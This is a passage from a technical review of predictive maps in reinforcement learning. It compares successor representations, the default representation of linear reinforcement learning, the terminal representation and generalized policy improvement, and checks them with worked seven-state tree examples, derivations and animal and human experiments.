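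The forced trials are the most obvious possible reason the two choice experiments disagree, although the later task also had more states and different rewards and settings. Running the same task with and without forced trials could test this. If the trials do matter, people's success on policy revaluation depends on how they first explored. To tell a random-policy SR from a slow-learning planner, Musial and colleagues suggest adding more trials in the later states after the change. The planner would gradually learn the new links and improve, while the SR agent would still fail from the start state.

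The gap between reward and transition revaluation was much smaller in the bar (odds ratio about 9) than in the apartment (about 73), and the fitted models gave more weight to model-free learning in the bar. This held for both high-risk and low-risk drinkers. Heavier drinkers did not rely more on an SR, although the researchers had expected them to.

### Detours and unrewarded exploration in animals

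The original versions of these tasks used rats, but the evidence on detours is weaker than is often assumed. Russek and colleagues describe the results of Tolman and Honzik's 1930 experiment as mixed. In many later studies, animals took the shortest open route after finding their usual one blocked, but they discovered the block on a run from the normal starting point, which would also give SR-TD the experience it needs to update the rows along the route. A proper test would have to show the animal the block in isolation, as in the simulations. The evidence from people is clearer. In a study by Simon and Daw, people moved through a maze whose layout kept changing, and SR-TD fitted their choices poorly compared with a planner.

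Experiments that disrupt replay in rats also leave open whether animals use SR-Dyna. During rest, cells in the hippocampus reactivate sequences from earlier journeys, and suppressing the brain events in which this happens slows maze learning. SR-Dyna would learn more slowly without replay, but so would Dyna-Q, which has no SR. A more telling experiment would suppress replay and then compare the three kinds of revaluation. If animals use SR-Dyna, they should still pass reward revaluation but fail the other two.

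Another way to look for policy dependence is to study how an animal's exploration before any reward affects its later learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) starts from two older findings in rats. In a 1946 maze study by Karn and Porter, two groups of rats explored without reward for the same length of time. For one group, each trial ended when the rat reached the place that would later hold food. The experimenters took the other rats out of the maze wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned the route to the food faster than rats with no exploration, and the rats whose trials had ended at the future food location learned fastest.

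The other study, by Sutherland and Linggard in 1982, used a pool with a hidden platform. Rats that had already experienced the platform in the position used for testing found it quickly. Rats that had experienced it in a different position were at first slower than rats new to the pool, but became faster than the new rats after finding the correct position.

Menezes and colleagues simulated these designs with a neural-network version of the SR, in a 10 by 10 grid and a maze modelled on Tolman's. Agents had 50 trials without reward, then 50 with a reward at the goal. In targeted exploration, a trial ended when the agent reached the future goal. In mistargeted exploration, it ended at another location; they tested this only in the grid. In continuous exploration, the agent started from various places and each trial ran to the time limit. Averaged over 30 runs, all three groups learned faster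 than agents that had not explored, and the targeted group was fastest. With images as input, the mistargeted group did worst of all in the earliest rewarded trials, much like the rats in the pool.

The researchers' explanation is that the exploration had already biased the forecast. After targeted exploration, the successor features near the goal resembled those of an agent that had fully learned the rewarded task. When the researchers multiplied the forecasts by the true reward, the resulting values were also higher far from the goal after targeted exploration, and they more often favored the best action. Dyna-DQN, a replay method without an SR, showed no such differences between the kinds of exploration.

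It is less clear that the agents' choices during exploration caused the tilt. Let g be the goal and τ the number of steps until the agent first reaches it. For any fixed policy,

M(s,g) = E[γ^τ] × M(g,g)

because every visit to g comes at or after the first one. How the trial continues after the agent reaches g affects only M(g,g), which is the same for every starting state. If two agents explore with the same policy, and only one has its trials end at g, their exact forecasts for g therefore differ by a constant factor. With a single reward at g, both agents rank all places in the same order and choose the same moves. The targeted agents' advantage must come from something else, such as a real difference in where they went, or learning errors that matter less when the values are larger.

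Both are possible here. Menezes and colleagues note that the learned reward weights were close to but not exactly zero during exploration, which made targeted agents slightly more likely to head for the goal. They also had the network replay an artificial step from the goal to itself, to imitate the time rats spent confined in the goal box. A state that leads only to itself has M(g,g) = 1/(1 − γ), the highest value possible, so this step raises the forecast for the goal everywhere. Without it, agents learned more slowly and less reliably, and some versions failed to learn the task.

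In mistargeted exploration, by contrast, a trial that ends at the wrong place cuts off any later visit to g. Forecasts for g are therefore too low from states where the agent tends to reach the wrong place first, which can change how those states rank. The simulations support the broader point that an SR reflects how exploration was organised, but some of this effect comes from where trials ended. The match with rats is also only qualitative. Karn and Porter gave their two groups equal time, while the simulated agents in continuous exploration always used the full trial and so had at least as much experience per trial as the targeted ones.

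One-way doors had a similar effect. In the simulated Tolman maze, doors that blocked the way back during exploration produced forecasts that pointed forwards. After the doors were removed, SR agents with this history learned the maze within a limit of 500 steps per trial, but SR agents that had explored without doors did not. Exploring with doors gave Dyna-DQN no such advantage. The SR agents' forecasts were out of date once the doors were gone, but they helped because the doors had pointed towards the goal. If the reward had appeared in the opposite direction, the same forecasts would probably have slowed the agents down.

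### Real walls and trained routes

Brain recordings can test more directly whether a map depends on the environment or on the animal's behaviour. Grid cells, found in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. One theory links these firing patterns to the eigenvectors of the SR, which are patterns over states that the SR matrix scales without changing their shape. Piray and Daw point out that, under this theory, the grid patterns should keep changing as the animal's policy changes, and that recordings do not show this.

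Derdikman and colleagues recorded grid cells while rats ran through zigzag corridors between real walls, and while rats ran the same zigzag in an open arena, where only training kept them on the route. The regular grid pattern broke up in the walled corridors but survived on the trained route.

If the rats make the same moves in both situations, T^π is the same, and so are M^π and its eigenvectors. Only P differs, because a rat in the open arena could cut across to the next lane. An SR for the current policy would therefore predict the same patterns in both. Suppose each lane is ten cells long and γ is 0.9. Two neighbouring cells in adjacent lanes can be 19 steps apart along the zigzag, so the SR's entry for a first visit from one to the other is 0.9^19, or about 0.14, whether or not there is a wall between them. If the rat stepped directly across, the entry would be 0.9. The grid cells'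 patterns seemed to depend on whether that step was possible, even though the rats had learned not to take it.

This is good evidence that grid cells don't encode an SR that closely follows current behaviour, but it doesn't show that they encode P. The walls also changed what the rats could see and touch, which may have disturbed the pattern without any change in a map of possible moves. An SR that is learned slowly could still reflect earlier free movement in the open arena. An SR for a fixed random policy would also change with walls but not with training, as would the default representation that Piray and Daw propose. The result also doesn't rule out a policy-dependent SR elsewhere in the brain, such as in the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex, where Russek and colleagues suggest it might be.

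## Planning from a fixed default policy

The simplest way to keep a forecast from depending on old rewards is to compute it for the uniform random policy, which takes every available action with equal probability. The people Musial and colleagues studied may have used this kind of forecast.

Such an SR also distinguishes a locked door from an unused one. Because the default policy tries every available action, inverting the SR reveals every possible move between states, but not which action produces it.

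### Why a random-policy forecast is not enough

With this SR, the agent handles the first reward change but not the second. The second change sets the rewards at states 4 to 7 to 30, 0, 20 and 20. The random policy earns an average of 15 from state 2 and 20 from state 3, so the agent goes to state 3 and collects 20 instead of the 30 available at state 4. Its forecast from state 2 gives half the weight to state 5, where it would never choose to go. The agent knows the transitions and the rewards, so its error of 15 at state 2 is entirely a policy gap.

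Other fixed policies have the same weakness. Suppose a policy goes from state 2 to state 4 with probability p. Under its SR, state 2 has a value of 30p, which is below 20 if p is less than 2/3. If states 4 and 5 swap rewards, the value becomes 30(1 − p), which is below 20 if p is more than 1/3. Every p therefore produces a wrong choice in at least one of the two cases. Piray and Daw note more generally that, for any given fixed policy, it is easy to construct a task on which its SR fails.

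The problem gets worse with depth. If reaching a reward of 30 takes ten correct choices between two actions, and everything else is worth nothing, the random-policy SR gives the reward a value at the start of 30/1,024, or about 0.03. Even a small reward close by would then appear more valuable.

### Replacing the maximum with a soft average

Linear reinforcement learning keeps the fixed policy but lets the agent depart from it for a penalty. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) introduced the mathematics for control engineering, where the fixed policy might be to let a rocket drift under gravity and the penalty might be the fuel used. Piray and Daw adapted it into a model of how brains plan, and they call the fixed policy the default policy, written μ here.

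The derivation assumes that each action leads to one known next state, written s_a for action a. The task ends at one of several end states, and there is no discounting. In every other state the agent chooses a set of probabilities π(a|s) and pays λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and μ:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ_a π(a|s) ln[ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ]

This is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant λ sets the price of a departure in units of reward. The best value the agent can reach, after paying, is

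v(s) = r(s) + max_π Σ_a π(a|s) [ v(s_a) − λ ln( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ) ]

Now define c(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) exp(v(s_a)/λ). Dividing each term of this sum by c(s) gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1:

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(v(s_a)/λ) / c(s)

Solving this for v(s_a) and substituting it into the bracket turns the whole sum into λ ln c(s) − λ KL(π‖π*). A divergence is never negative, so the best the agent can do is to make it zero by choosing π = π*. What remains is

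v(s) = r(s) + λ ln Σ_a μ(a|s) exp(v(s_a)/λ)

The maximum over actions has disappeared. In its place is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which is always between the ordinary average and the maximum, because large values dominate once exponentiated. Exponentiating both sides gives

exp(v(s)/λ) = exp(r(s)/λ) Σ_a μ(a|s) exp(v(s_a)/λ)

which is linear in the quantities exp(v/λ). The agent can therefore solve for all states at once, without first working out the best action at each later step.

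### The default representation

Let N stand for the non-terminal states and E for the end states. Collecting the linear equations for all non-terminal states and solving them gives

exp(v_N/λ) = Z_NN T^μ_NE exp(r_E/λ), where Z = (R^(−1) − T^μ)^(−1)

Z is the default representation (DR). T^μ is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the default policy, with zeros in the rows of the end states. R is a diagonal matrix whose entry for state s is exp(r(s)/λ), so the matching entry of R^(−1) is exp(−r(s)/λ). Z_NN is the block of Z for non-terminal states, T^μ_NE contains the default probabilities of stepping from each non-terminal state to each end state, and r_E lists the rewards at the end states. The exponentials apply entry by entry.

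When the rewards at the end states change, the agent exponentiates the new rewards, multiplies by the same two matrices and takes logarithms. The result is the exact optimum of the problem with the added cost, and it approximates the optimum of the original problem.

States 1 to 3 of the seven-state tree carry no reward, so their entries in R are all 1. With a uniform default policy, Z_NN is therefore identical to the uniform-policy SR for those states. The agent that failed the second reward change already had all the information about the environment that linear reinforcement learning needs. It failed because it averaged the rewards directly, instead of exponentiating them, averaging the results, and taking the logarithm.

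### How the price of departing affects the choice

After the second reward change, with μ uniform and λ = 5, the value of state 2 is

v(2) = 5 ln[ (e^(30/5) + e^(0/5)) / 2 ] ≈ 26.5

State 3 is worth 20 for any λ, because both of its end states are worth 20. The agent now correctly prefers state 2. With λ = 50, the same formula gives state 2 a value of about 17.2, so the agent wrongly prefers state 3.

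| λ | Value of state 2 | Value of state 3 | Better-looking move from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 | 20 | 1 → 2 (right) |
| 5 | 26.5 | 20 | 1 → 2 (right) |
| 50 | 17.2 | 20 | 1 → 3 (wrong) |
| Very large | 15 | 20 | 1 → 3 (wrong) |

The preference switches at a λ of about 20.8. As λ grows, the penalty for departing from the default policy outweighs the benefit, and the value approaches 15, the random-policy SR's estimate. As λ approaches zero, the value approaches the true optimum of 30.

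A simple bound shows how much value the approximation can lose. Suppose the agent is one step from the end, and action a leads to a reward of r. The average of exponentials includes the term μ(a) exp(r/λ), and all its other terms are positive, so

v ≥ r − λ ln(1/μ(a))

With two equally likely actions and λ = 5, the loss is at most 5 ln 2, or about 3.5. On a longer route, the agent may lose this much at every choice. With λ = 1, the value of the reward of 30 behind ten choices is at least 30 − 10 ln 2, or about 23.1. The random-policy SR divides the reward by 2 at each choice, while linear reinforcement learning subtracts a constant, so distant rewards still noticeably affect its values.

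An agent that ranks states correctly can still make the wrong move, because π* assigns probabilities to moves. With λ = 5, the agent goes from state 1 to state 2 only 79% of the time. It could instead always take the move with the highest value, but that policy is not optimal under the cost.

Both problems favour a small λ. Todorov notes that the method can approximate shortest-path problems to arbitrary precision. In practice, numerical range and precision limit how small λ can be, because the method multiplies very small occupancies by very large exponentiated rewards. Piray and Daw used λ = 1 in most simulations but raised it to 10 for policy revaluation, where the large rewards would have made the exponentials overflow. They suggest that a brain would face a similar limit because neurons have limited firing rates and precision.

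### When old rewards shape the default

Everything so far depends on μ being unrelated to earlier goals. Suppose instead that μ comes from the agent's old habits and gives the move from 2 to 4 a probability of only 0.01. With λ = 5, the value of state 2 after the second change becomes

v(2) = 5 ln( 0.01 e^6 + 0.99 ) ≈ 8.1

and the agent goes to state 3. The bound allows a loss of up to 5 ln 100, or about 23. Reducing λ below about 2.2 would put the two states back in the right order, so old habits matter less here than in an SR, but they still matter. If μ gives the move a probability of exactly zero, no λ helps. Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, states the restriction explicitly: a transition that is impossible under the default dynamics stays impossible under any control. The agent would value state 2 at 0, just as if the door to state 4 were locked.

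Piray and Daw do let the default policy learn in some simulations, to model habits. After each move, they shift the default probability of that move 1% of the way towards 1 and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a state has two actions and the agent always takes the same one, the probability q of the other after n visits follows

1/q = 2 + 0.01n

After 1,000 visits, q is 1/12. In the tree with λ = 5, this would reduce the value of state 2 after the second change to 17.7. The agent starts to make the wrong choice after about 550 visits. With λ = 1, it would still value state 2 at about 27.5 after 1,000 visits.

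An agent trained its default in this way for 1,000 episodes in a four-room environment with a fixed goal. It then did better than an agent with a uniform default when the goal moved within the same room, but worse when the goal moved to another room. In the second case, it tended to enter the room where the goal used to be. A trained default, like an ordinary SR, is useful to the extent that new goals resemble old ones.

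Piray and Daw describe the method as insensitive to the default, and report that it solves policy revaluation even when the default is the optimised policy from training. In the tree, this holds for the first reward change but not the second. With λ = 10, a uniform default and the training rewards, the optimised policy goes from state 2 to state 4 with probability 0.27, because a large λ keeps the agent's choices soft. With that policy as the new default, the agent values state 2 at 28.1 and state 3 at 18.9 after the first change, and chooses correctly. After the second change, it values state 2 at 18.1 and state 3 at 20, and chooses wrongly. With the uniform default and the same λ, it would have valued state 2 at 23.6 and chosen correctly, so a single round of training was enough to cause the error.

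These biases are a matter of degree, which is part of the model's appeal to psychologists. In the Stroop task, people have to name the colour of a printed word that spells a different colour, and they often read the word instead. Piray and Daw gave colour naming a default probability of 0.2 and a reward of 2. With λ = 1, the formula for π* gives the agent about a 65% chance of naming the colour. Doubling the reward would raise this to about 93%. Real participants also make fewer such errors when correct answers earn money.

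If every option has the same reward, π* equals μ, so the agent's choices reflect only its default policy. Piray and Daw use this to explain an experiment in which a cue that had once signalled a food made rats press the lever for that food, even when they were no longer hungry. In the simulation, earlier exposure to the cue raised the default probability of the matching outcome from 0.33 to 0.5. All rewards were zero, so the simulated agent had no preference, and an observer who inferred one from its choices would be wrong.

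### Tests in trees, mazes and games of chance

Piray and Daw tested the approximation on seven-level decision trees. Each state had two successors and a random cost between 0 and 10, and the agent had to find the lowest-cost path to the bottom. They compared linear reinforcement learning with planners that looked one to six levels ahead and used the exact average cost of the remaining subtree beyond that depth. The one-level planner is equivalent to the random-policy SR. Over 100 trees, the average cost of linear reinforcement learning was near optimal. This result supports the approximation but does not test reuse, because each new tree changed the costs along the path and so needed its own DR.

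A maze of 10 by 10 cells, 20 of them blocked, tested reuse more directly. Piray and Daw computed one DR with a constant cost of 1 per cell, then used it to plan from every cell to every other. All the routes were as short as those from exact planning. Making a cell the goal changes only that cell's row in R^(−1) − T^μ, and the DR can absorb such a change without a full matrix inversion. If d is the change in the row and e is a column with a single 1 at the changed state, then

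Z_new = Z − (Z e d Z) / (1 + d Z e)

The same formula handles a new barrier, with one correction for each state whose moves have changed. In a simulated detour task, the agent corrected its DR this way and took the open route. An SR allows a similar correction, but Piray and Daw point out that the corrected SR would still describe the training policy, which is wrong for the blocked maze.

Piray and Daw also simulated an experiment in which rats found food in two end boxes and then received shocks in one of them. The model avoided the path to the shock box without retraining. It also passed the policy revaluation task of Russek and colleagues, but so does the SR for the uniform random policy, as Piray and Daw acknowledge, so that result alone does not show an advantage over this simpler repair. The seven-level trees and the second change in the seven-state tree do show an advantage.

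The method is harder to apply when actions have random outcomes. Its derivation assumes that the agent can set the probabilities of its next states directly, but in many environments no action can do that. Piray and Daw work around this by planning as if the agent had full control, then choosing the actions whose real transitions come closest to the planned ones. This works in a well-known two-step task where each first action leads to its usual next state 70% of the time. The simulated agent adjusted its choices after common and rare transitions much as people do.

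It fails in a task where the first choice is between a gamble and a safer state. Once the agent enters the gamble, both of its actions lead to a reward of 10 or a loss of 10 with equal probability, so the gamble is worth 0 on average and the other state is worth more. Linear reinforcement learning chooses the gamble. With λ = 1, it values the gamble at

ln[ (e^10 + e^(−10)) / 2 ] ≈ 9.3

as though the agent could pay a small cost to make the coin land on the right side. Choosing the closest available actions afterwards cannot correct this, because the overestimate has already affected the earlier choice. The agent's error comes neither from false beliefs about the transitions nor from a wrong reward, and the default policy is not to blame either, since both actions in the gamble do the same thing. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make more errors in such tasks or take longer to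 plan, which nobody had tested when they wrote.

### Rewards along the way

The most serious objection to treating the DR as pure world knowledge is that R contains rewards. Piray and Daw criticise the SR because goal information "inseparably infects the map". Their own matrix, the DR, excludes the end rewards if one uses only the block Z_NN, but it includes the rewards of all the states along the way.

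Suppose state 2 has a toll of 15 and the end rewards are those of the second change. With λ = 5 and a uniform default, state 2 is worth 26.5 − 15 = 11.5, so the agent rightly prefers state 3. If the toll is then removed, the transitions and the default policy stay the same, but the agent's stored Z_NN still includes the toll. The agent continues to value state 2 at 11.5 and goes to state 3, even though it could now collect 30 at state 4. In an SR, the toll would be an entry in the reward vector, and the matrix would not need to change. Comparing the agent's DR with the correct one would reveal an error in the map, although only the agent's reward information is outdated.

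Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, make the dependence explicit by writing both matrices as sums over all paths τ from s to s':

SR: M^π(s,s') = Σ_τ Pr^π(τ) γ^(steps in τ)

DR: Z(s,s') = Σ_τ Pr^μ(τ) exp( (total reward along τ)/λ )

Here Pr^π(τ) is the probability of the path under π. The SR discounts a path by its length, whereas the DR discounts it by its cost. If every step costs the same amount k, Z_NN is a constant multiple of an SR with γ = exp(−k/λ). For example, k = 1 and λ = 10 give γ ≈ 0.90. Tse and colleagues prove that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors when they use the same policy and every state has the same negative reward. The objection therefore matters only where some steps cost more than others. Piray and Daw accept that it has consequences for the brain, and predict that hills or rough ground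 will stretch the map formed by grid cells.

An observer can recover these rewards by inverting the full matrix Z, which gives R^(−1) − T^μ. The default probabilities from a non-terminal state s add up to 1, so the row for s in the inverse adds up to exp(−r(s)/λ) − 1, which gives r(s) in units of λ. The row for an end state has exp(−r(s)/λ) as its only nonzero entry, so the full DR reveals the end rewards as well.

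If the agent learns that the toll has gone, it can repair the matrix with little computation, because the correction formula also works for changed rewards. The greater difficulty is deciding which outcomes to treat as end states. Piray and Daw treat food, shocks and similar outcomes as end states and everything else as a constant penalty for travel, which fits their tasks. But if an agent collects several objects on one trip, as in the test environment of Barreto and colleagues, the objects are not end states, and changing their value changes the DR. Treating each object as the end of its own episode avoids this, but the agent then no longer plans the whole trip at once.

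### Learning the default representation

Tse and colleagues derive a rule for learning the DR from individual moves. After a step from a non-terminal state s to s' with reward r, the agent updates every entry in the row for s:

Z(s,j) ← Z(s,j) + α [ exp(r/λ)(1_{s=j} + Z(s',j)) − Z(s,j) ]

where 1_{s=j} is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. This resembles the temporal-difference rule for the SR, with exp(r/λ) in the role of the discount factor. It requires negative rewards in all non-terminal states, to make sure that the factor is below 1. Large costs make it tiny. In their grid worlds an ordinary step cost 1 and some tiles cost 20, so with λ = 1.3 the factor for a costly tile was about 0.0000002. They raised λ from 1 to 1.3 and used high-precision arithmetic to avoid numerical errors.

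The rule also assumes the agent's moves come from μ. Learning from moves chosen by another policy π without a correction would bring back the policy dependence that μ was meant to remove. The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each observed outcome by μ(a|s)/π(a|s). Bazarjani and Piray, in *Efficient Learning of Predictive Maps for Flexible Planning*, combine it with temporal-difference learning to learn a map that does not depend on the agent's current policy. They report that their model also accounts for people's graded biases in replanning better than earlier models do.

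The correction can require much more data. If the agent goes from state 2 to state 4 one time in a hundred and the default probability is one half, each such move counts 50 times. The estimate of the default probability is right on average, but its variance is 99 times as high as it would be if the agent followed μ, so the agent needs 99 times as many visits for the same accuracy.

Tse and colleagues omit the importance sampling correction in one of their experiments. Their exploration method, RACE, repeatedly learns a DR, derives a multi-step routine from its main eigenvector, and uses the routine to gather more data. They treat the moves made during these routines as if they came from the default policy, because the correction is complicated for routines. The routines depend on rewards through the DR, so the matrix RACE learns is no longer strictly the one for a uniform default.

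### Storing only where the agent ends up

To compute values, an agent needs only the product Z_NN T^μ_NE. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning this product directly and call it the terminal representation (TR). It has one row for each non-terminal state and one column for each end state. For the seven-state tree with a uniform default, it is:

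| Starting from | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| State 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying a state's row by the exponentiated end rewards, exp(r/λ), gives exp(v/λ) for that state. Each column is the solution, in terms of exp(v/λ), to a simple task in which one end state has a reward of 0 and all others have a reward of negative infinity. The solution to a new task is the sum of these columns, each weighted by exp(r/λ) for its end state.

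To learn the TR, the agent moves the row for s towards exp(r/λ) times the row for s'. The row for an end state has a 1 in that state's own column and zeros elsewhere. Esterhuysen and Jonsson prove that this converges under standard conditions on the learning rate. Unlike planning with the DR, planning with the TR does not require the agent to know T^μ_NE separately. Tse and colleagues had already removed that requirement with "default features", which describe the end states by features instead of listing them. The TR is the special case with one feature for each end state.

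The smaller matrix contains less information about the environment. Its row for state 1 would be the same if state 1 led directly to all four end states, without states 2 and 3. The table compares the matrices for the tree when states 1 to 3 may have rewards.

| Matrix | Numbers stored | Depends on | Rewards of states 1 to 3 | End rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-policy SR | 49 | Transitions, uniform policy | Absent | Absent |
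| Full DR | 49 | Transitions, μ, rewards, λ | Present | Present |
| Block Z_NN | 9 | Transitions, μ, rewards, λ | Present | Absent |
| TR | 12 | Transitions, μ, rewards, λ | Present | Absent |

The end rewards in the full DR can affect results that use its main eigenvector. Esterhuysen and Jonsson prove that this eigenvector singles out the best end state if that state's reward is high enough compared with the rewards along the way. The condition holds in the grid worlds of Tse and colleagues, where the goal reward is 0, each step's reward is at most −1, and λ = 1.3. The theorem does not strictly cover their eigenvectors, because they averaged the matrix with its transpose before computing them, but it is a reason to doubt that such eigenvectors are independent of the goal.

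### Results against the successor representation

Tse and colleagues used the eigenvectors for reward shaping, which gives a learning agent extra hints about whether it is making progress. In four grid worlds, the shortest path to the goal crossed tiles that carried a penalty of 20. Agents with hints from the DR learned to go around these tiles and earned clearly more reward than agents with hints from the SR. Without the penalty tiles, the two did about equally well, so the DR's advantage comes from the rewards it contains. The agents received the eigenvectors before training began, so only the DR agents started out with information about where the penalty tiles were.

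In another comparison, the agent received a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, with the size of each matrix row used as a rough count of visits to a state. Both research groups tested this with Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, in RiverSwim and SixArms, two small environments that are hard to explore. The table shows average total reward in thousands.

| Environment and study | Sarsa alone | With SR | With DR | With TR |
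|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, Tse and colleagues | 25 | 1,206 | 2,964 | – |
| RiverSwim, Esterhuysen and Jonsson | 23 | 98 | 2,933 | 2,906 |
| SixArms, Tse and colleagues | 265 | 1,066 | 3,518 | – |
| SixArms, Esterhuysen and Jonsson | 276 | 678 | 3,127 | 2,443 |

The DR did best in all four rows, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The SR's score in RiverSwim differs twelvefold between the studies, although Esterhuysen and Jonsson reran the experiment with the published settings. In the earlier SixArms experiment, the confidence intervals for the SR and the DR were wider than the averages.

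Transfer to new rewards tests the separation claim most directly. Tse and colleagues placed four goals in a four-room grid and repeatedly changed what the goals were worth. An agent with default features immediately had a good policy for each new set of rewards, and it earned more than agents with successor features learned for various numbers of policies. Esterhuysen and Jonsson found that the TR did as well as default features. Both experiments changed only the end rewards, the only kind of change these methods can handle without updating what they have stored. Tse and colleagues caution that the comparison is not evidence against successor features in general, because these still apply when the reward of any state changes.

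## Storing or conditioning on many policies

A fixed default policy keeps old goals out of the forecast, but the agent then has to plan from behaviour it would never choose. The alternative is to accept that every forecast depends on a policy and give the agent forecasts for many policies. It can store the forecasts separately, or train one network that takes a description of a policy and returns that policy's forecast.

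### Taking the best of several policies

Barreto and colleagues proposed the library in the same paper as successor features. Suppose the agent has stored ψ for n policies, typically the best ones for n earlier tasks. When new reward weights w arrive, it evaluates all the stored policies and chooses

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^(π_i)(s,a)·w

This is generalized policy improvement. The agent repeats the calculation in every state, so it can start with a move that looks good under one stored policy and finish with a move that looks good under another. Barreto and colleagues prove that if every stored action value is within ε of the truth, then

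Q^π(s,a) ≥ max_i Q^(π_i)(s,a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With exact forecasts, the agent therefore does at least as well as the best stored policy from every starting point.

Suppose the library for the seven-state tree holds the training policy, which goes from 2 to 5 and from 3 to 6, and the best policy after the first change, which goes from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 6. After the second change, moving from 1 to 2 is worth 0 under the training policy and 30 under the other policy, while moving from 1 to 3 is worth 20 under both. The agent therefore correctly goes to state 2 and then to state 4, which it could not do with either the training SR or the uniform-policy SR.

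Suppose the reward at state 7 rises from 20 to 50, so that the end states are worth 30, 0, 20 and 50. Both stored policies go from state 3 to state 6, so neither forecast from state 1 includes a visit to state 7. The agent still prefers state 2 and earns 30. If it started at state 3, it would earn the 50, because forecasts there take the first move as given, and the forecast for moving to state 7 is correct.

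| Stored policies | Value of 1 → 2 | Value of 1 → 3 | Reward earned from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training policy only | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Training and first-change policies | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Both, plus one that goes from 3 to 7 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

In the top row, the agent has only the training policy. It goes to state 3 for the 20 at state 6, but once there it chooses state 7, which is better. Surprisingly, adding a good policy to the library lowers the agent's return by 20. Barreto and colleagues say that a library does at least as well as any subset of it, but the tree is a counterexample. Their theorem does not imply this claim, because it only compares the agent with the individual stored policies, and the better of those two earns 30.

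A well-chosen library of two policies avoids the problem in this tree. One policy always takes the lower-numbered branch and the other always takes the higher-numbered branch. Together they reach every end state from both 2 and 3, so the agent chooses correctly whatever the end states are worth. But the number of policies needed grows quickly with the depth of the tree. In a tree with ten successive choices, 512 end states lie below each first move, and a deterministic policy reaches only one of them after that move, so the agent needs 512 stored policies to be sure of the right first move for every set of end rewards.

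### How far a library reaches

Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss on a new task in terms of its distance from the old ones. If policy π_j is optimal for weights w_j, then

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) ( φ_max min_j |w − w_j| + ε )

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The reasoning takes only a few steps. Changing the weights from w to w_j changes the value of any fixed policy by at most φ_max |w − w_j|/(1 − γ). The best policy for w loses at most that much when the weights become w_j, where π_j is at least as good, and π_j loses at most the same amount again when the weights change back. That gives the factor of 2. Generalized policy improvement does at least as well as π_j, up to the errors that ε covers.

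When the forecasts are exact, ε is zero and the distance term alone bounds the policy gap, so the gap is small if the agent has already solved a similar task. But the bound is often very loose. In the tree, an episode collects only one reward, so 1/(1 − γ) becomes 1. The second change is 37.4 from the training weights, which gives a bound of 75, while the actual loss from state 1 with only the training policy is 10. Adding the first-change policy reduces the bound to 49 and the loss to zero. With a reward of 50 at state 7, adding the same policy lowers the bound from 118 to 104, but the loss rises from 0 to 20.

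Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how much two optimal policies differ. Doubling every training reward moves w by 22.4 but doesn't change the optimal policy. Measuring distance to the nearest positive multiple of w_j fixes this particular problem, because π_j is optimal for every such multiple and the bound holds for the nearest one.

To guarantee good behaviour on any task, the agent can spread its stored tasks over the whole space of weights, which Barreto and colleagues compare to building a library of skills. The number of policies again grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten values for each weight, four features require 10,000 policies. To save memory, they suggest storing a new policy only when its task's weights are far enough from those of every stored task.

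In the experiments, far fewer policies were still useful. In one test, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. The values of the three object classes changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. With successor features, the agent's average return was more than twice that of a method that reused old policies without them, and that method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 target positions and also improved on 8 others. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already specified which places might matter, and only the policies had to generalize.

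Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the bound to rewards that the features cannot express by adding a term for the distance between the true reward and the closest one that the features can express. More policies do not reduce this term. The same paper proposes using the rewards of earlier tasks as the features. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary action value, which measures how well one old policy serves one old goal. This makes it hard to describe the occupancy factor as knowledge of the world. In the tree, the training rewards and the first-change rewards are both zero at state 7, so every weighted sum of them is zero there too, and the agent could not represent a reward at state 7 even if one of its policies went there.

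### Choosing a map by its reward context

Madarasz argues that generalized policy improvement can pick the wrong forecast. Suppose one stored policy heads straight for an old goal next to the new one but never reaches the new goal. Another policy wanders the maze and occasionally hits the new goal. Only the wandering policy's forecast gives the new goal any value, so the agent follows that policy, even though the direct one would have brought it close to the new goal.

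Madarasz's algorithm keeps several successor maps, each with a probability. At every step it samples a map according to these probabilities and chooses the action with the highest value under that map and the current reward weights. To estimate which map fits, it averages the rewards it received shortly before and after each state and compares the result with the averages typical of each map's context. If none fits, it can create a new context. Similar goals therefore share a map, and goals in different parts of the maze get different ones.

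Madarasz tested this algorithm in a maze where the start and the goal moved every 20 trials. The maze had interior walls, so that an SR for the uniform policy could not find the best routes. The agents were told where each new goal was, so they only had to find a route to it. With four maps, the algorithm needed fewer total steps than either a single SR or generalized policy improvement with four maps. It did best without random exploration, whereas the others needed some. Generalized policy improvement did worse with ten maps than with four, so having too few maps does not explain its poorer performance. The counterexample in the tree is one possible reason. Another is that the maps were still being learned, and a maximum over a larger number of inaccurate values is more likely to pick an overestimate.

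The algorithm also did better in a version with penalties and unannounced goal changes, even though the competing library received a signal when the task changed. A control that switched between maps at random did worse, so the variety of maps alone does not explain the advantage.

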